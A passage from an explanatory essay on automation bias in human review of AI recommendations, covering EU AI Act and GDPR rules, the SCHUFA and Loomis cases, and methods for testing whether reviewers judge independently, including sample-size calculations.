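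The article comes closest to requiring independent review in its rule on AI that identifies people from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule allows both people to see the AI's match before they judge it, so the match could lead them to make the same mistake.

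Article 14 may not apply to some systems in the listed areas, because providers can assess for themselves whether their system poses a significant risk. One exception covers systems not meant to "replace or influence" a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone could prove a system had no influence. In before-and-after experiments, people complete an assessment before they see the advice, and they still typically move about a third of the way towards it.

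### Whether training and warnings help

There is little evidence that telling people about automation bias reduces it much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training could not prevent it, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong suggestions still made trained physicians perform worse. In one experiment by Vicente and Matute, warnings significantly reduced the errors people carried over from an AI, but in another the result was unclear.

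American courts have more experience with measures against racial and gender bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list proposals such as reminding judges that they are fallible, slowing the pace of decisions and keeping records that might reveal a pattern. They caution that automation bias is mainly a problem of attention. If so, a reminder may do little for a tired reviewer with 60 cases left. A smaller caseload might help more, even without making the reviewer more aware of the bias.

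A general warning can also make decisions worse if the AI is usually right and the warning leads reviewers to reject good advice along with bad. Training on the specific information an AI lacks is more promising, because it could help reviewers tell which recommendations to reject. The child-protection workers in Grimon and Mills's study had this kind of training and did better with the tool, but we can't tell how much the training contributed.

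Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. This omission could encourage providers to design systems that make reviewers too ready to reject the output. The resulting mistakes would harm deployers and the people whose cases they decide. Lawmakers may have deliberately accepted these mistakes, on the view that a human error is better than handing the decision to a machine.

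The July 2026 regulation also softened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. An agency could presumably comply by running a course without checking whether it changed anyone's decisions.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A narrow reading would let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

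The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the details of its method secret, and said the lenders made the decisions.

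The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the refusal, and the lender would be unable to, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A company may produce such a score only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

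The test is therefore how much the score determines the outcome, and a lender's formal power to ignore it is not enough. The court did not say how to measure this. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. This finding shows how often banks act in line with a low score, but they might have refused many of the same people without seeing it. A bank that knows little else about its applicants probably would not have. The test could also miss weaker influence, such as when a caseworker approves a claim against the AI's advice but adds conditions because of it.

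The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less certain how it applies to an agency that uses its own AI. Laux and Ruschemeier read it broadly. They think a decision could count as automated even if the reviewer had the power to reject the AI's output and understood automation bias. On that reading, an agency could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still break the GDPR.

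### A score that a judge may consider

The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. He scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores.

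Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not check whether the scores were accurate. The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but that the score cannot be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Any report containing the scores must also warn judges that:

- the method is secret
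- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool needs constant monitoring as populations change.

In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" the risk score but not "rely" on it. This distinction seems hard to enforce. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

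The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he had used the COMPAS score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. This may be true, but his saying so is weak evidence, because the estate agents in Northcraft and Neale's experiment denied using a number that had influenced them. The score was not an independent second opinion either, because COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file, and the judge had also relied on Loomis's record.

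The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also quoted guidance that corrections staff should be expected to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases. The guidance allows staff to disagree, but the 10% figure would be a poor test of independence because staff could reach it by overriding a few scores they agreed with.

### Whether oversight duties shift the blame

None of these laws requires an institution to find out what its reviewers would have decided without the advice. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green called this a basic flaw in policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. In his view, if people cannot do the checking the policy expects, the policy makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the system causes. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that a person can remain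 responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they are.

The evidence gives this criticism some support. When Schlicker and colleagues caused an AI heart-sound classifier to fail completely, most participants did not report a change, even when asked directly. It would be unfair for a hospital to blame a doctor for missing a failure that most colleagues would also miss, particularly if the hospital had set the workload and told the doctor that the AI was 96% accurate.

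One reply is that the AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, who must give reviewers the training, authority and support they need. Another is that reviewers sometimes improve decisions. In the Dane County trial, the judge made fewer errors than automatically following the risk score would have produced, so removing the judge would have made the decisions worse.

Green's proposal allows human review, but requires agencies to show evidence that the review works and get public approval before they adopt an algorithm. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a reviewer should count as a safeguard before being tested. Placing the legal duty on the agency protects caseworkers only if the agency checks whether they can do the job.

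Courts are badly placed to check this afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, and that recreating a past decision's conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who might look at time stamps for signs of inattention. A five-second decision is suspicious, but spending ten minutes on a case doesn't guarantee independence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight process by experiment could be the "gold standard". An institution that handles many similar cases can do much of this testing during its ordinary work.

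### Recording a judgement before the advice

The simplest check is to ask reviewers for their own decision in a random sample of cases before they see the AI's advice. The welfare agency's software could select one application in 20, hide the recommendation until the caseworker has entered a decision, and lock that entry. The caseworker should also record how confident they are and any conditions they would attach, such as extra documents or a later review. After seeing the advice, they enter a final decision in the same form.

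The log can reveal whether the advice influenced a caseworker who overrode it, because it shows any conditions the caseworker added only after seeing the advice. In some of the sampled cases, the caseworker should review the case again without any advice, so that the agency can estimate how often people change their minds without it.

The main drawback is the time required. If the extra step takes five minutes per case, it adds about 17 hours over 200 cases. The check also has the same limits as any before-and-after measure. Answering first can make reviewers cling to their own view, and long use of the AI can influence even their first answers.

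The ethical risks are small as long as nobody has to wait for an urgent decision. But reviewers will be less candid if they think managers will use their first answers against them, so the agency should tell reviewers in advance how it will use the records.

### Withholding the advice at random

To see how advice affects reviewers who do not have to give their own answer before seeing it, the agency can show the advice for a random half of applications and hide it for the rest, while the software stores the hidden recommendations. Comparing the two halves shows the average effect of the advice on approvals, requests for documents or anything else the agency records, but not which individual decisions changed.

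The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose caseworkers approve 30% of applications without advice, and the agency wants to be able to detect a rise to 40%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. It also uses a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

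n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.4, and p is their average, 0.35. The significance level gives 1.96 and the power gives 0.84. The two square roots are 0.675 and 0.671, so the top of the fraction is about 3.56. Dividing by 0.1², or 0.01, gives 356 cases in each group, or 712 altogether, and smaller effects need far more cases.

| Approvals without advice | Approvals with advice | Cases needed in each group |
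|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,377 |

If the agency randomises caseworkers instead of applications, it needs more cases because decisions by the same caseworker tend to be alike. The standard correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per caseworker and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same caseworker. With 20 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 695 cases, or 35 caseworkers.

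The agency should also analyse separately the applications the AI would approve and those it would refuse. If caseworkers follow both kinds of recommendation, the extra approvals and refusals can cancel out, leaving the overall approval rate unchanged. Each comparison needs enough cases of its own.

Withholding AI advice is easiest to justify before an institution adopts a system, when unaided decisions are normal practice and nobody knows whether the AI helps. It is much harder to justify when the AI is known to find cancers that doctors miss. In that case, a hospital could hide the advice until the doctor has recorded a decision, and reveal it before anyone acts on that decision. The recorded decision shows what the doctor did without advice, and the patient still benefits from the AI. Urgent cases should stay out of the trial, and the hospital should decide in advance when to stop it.

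### Comparing thresholds as well as agreement

If approvals rise from 30% to 40%, the agency won't know whether caseworkers have become better at recognising eligible applicants or just more willing to approve. To find out, it needs a reliable judgement of whether each applicant is eligible, for example from a panel of senior staff who have not seen the AI's advice. The next table gives invented results for 1,000 applications in each group, 200 of them from eligible applicants.

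| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants approved | 140 of 200 (70%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Ineligible applicants approved | 160 of 800 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| All approvals | 300 (30%) | 400 (40%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.16 | −0.16 |

The caseworkers are no better at telling eligible applicants from ineligible ones, but they now approve applications on weaker evidence. Of the 100 extra approvals, 20 went to eligible people and 80 to ineligible ones. This is an improvement only if refusing someone in real hardship is more than four times as bad as paying someone who does not qualify. The agency has to decide whether it is, because the statistics don't measure how bad each error is.

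The panel makes this check expensive, although the panel could review a random sample instead of every case. When it finds that a caseworker wrongly refused a real applicant, the agency should reopen the case as well as count the error.

### Planting wrong advice

An institution can test directly whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by adding cases with advice it knows is wrong. An agency, for example, could take closed applications with well-established answers, remove the names, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into the caseworkers' ordinary work. In some, it could leave out a warning the AI should have given, to test for omission errors.

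A second group of caseworkers should judge the same applications without advice, and a third group with correct advice. Suppose caseworkers given wrong advice make the AI's mistake in 40 of 100 planted cases, and those without advice make the same mistake in 25. The wrong advice then accounts for only about 15 of the 40. The results from the third group show whether caseworkers can distinguish correct advice from wrong advice or accept most of the advice they get.

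Small tests can be falsely reassuring. Reviewers who reject all 30 planted mistakes might still accept nearly 10% of such mistakes in the long run. But planting too many mistakes would teach reviewers to distrust the AI and make the test unlike their normal work.

The planted cases must never affect a real person. Using closed files allows an institution to avoid this, but a fake test result in a hospital's live records could lead to real treatment, so hospitals should use a separate system. Staff should know that the institution plants cases, though not which ones. They should also know whether the results could affect their jobs.

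This method requires a right answer, which does not always exist. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI that selects three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum the provider set as its fairness standard. But a reviewer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not use the provider's figure. In such cases, an employer can measure whether the AI influenced its reviewers, but cannot show that the influence was a mistake, because there is no agreed answer.

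### Asking for the case against the advice

The last check is to ask reviewers, in a sample of cases, to write down the strongest argument against the AI's recommendation before they decide. If the AI recommends refusing a claim because the rent is unusually low, a good answer might cite a letter in the file showing that the applicant rents from a relative. A colleague who has read the file without seeing the AI's advice can judge whether the reviewer found the most important objection.

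Asking the reviewer to write an objection to the advice shows whether they have considered the evidence on the other side. This would have been useful in Anthropic's trial, where the agent mostly argued for one side. But it doesn't measure how much the advice influenced the reviewer, who can write an excellent objection and still give the advice too much weight.

Each answer might take a few minutes to write and longer to mark. The exercise can also change the decision, because someone who has just argued against good advice may persuade themselves to reject it. The agency should therefore ask for objections in randomly chosen cases and compare how often reviewers then accept right and wrong advice. Applicants may be entitled to see what caseworkers write about them, so caseworkers need to know that an objection is part of an exercise and should still be fair to the applicant. Caseworkers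 also need to write the objection themselves, because a language model could produce a convincing one in seconds, which wouldn't show whether the caseworker had thought of it.
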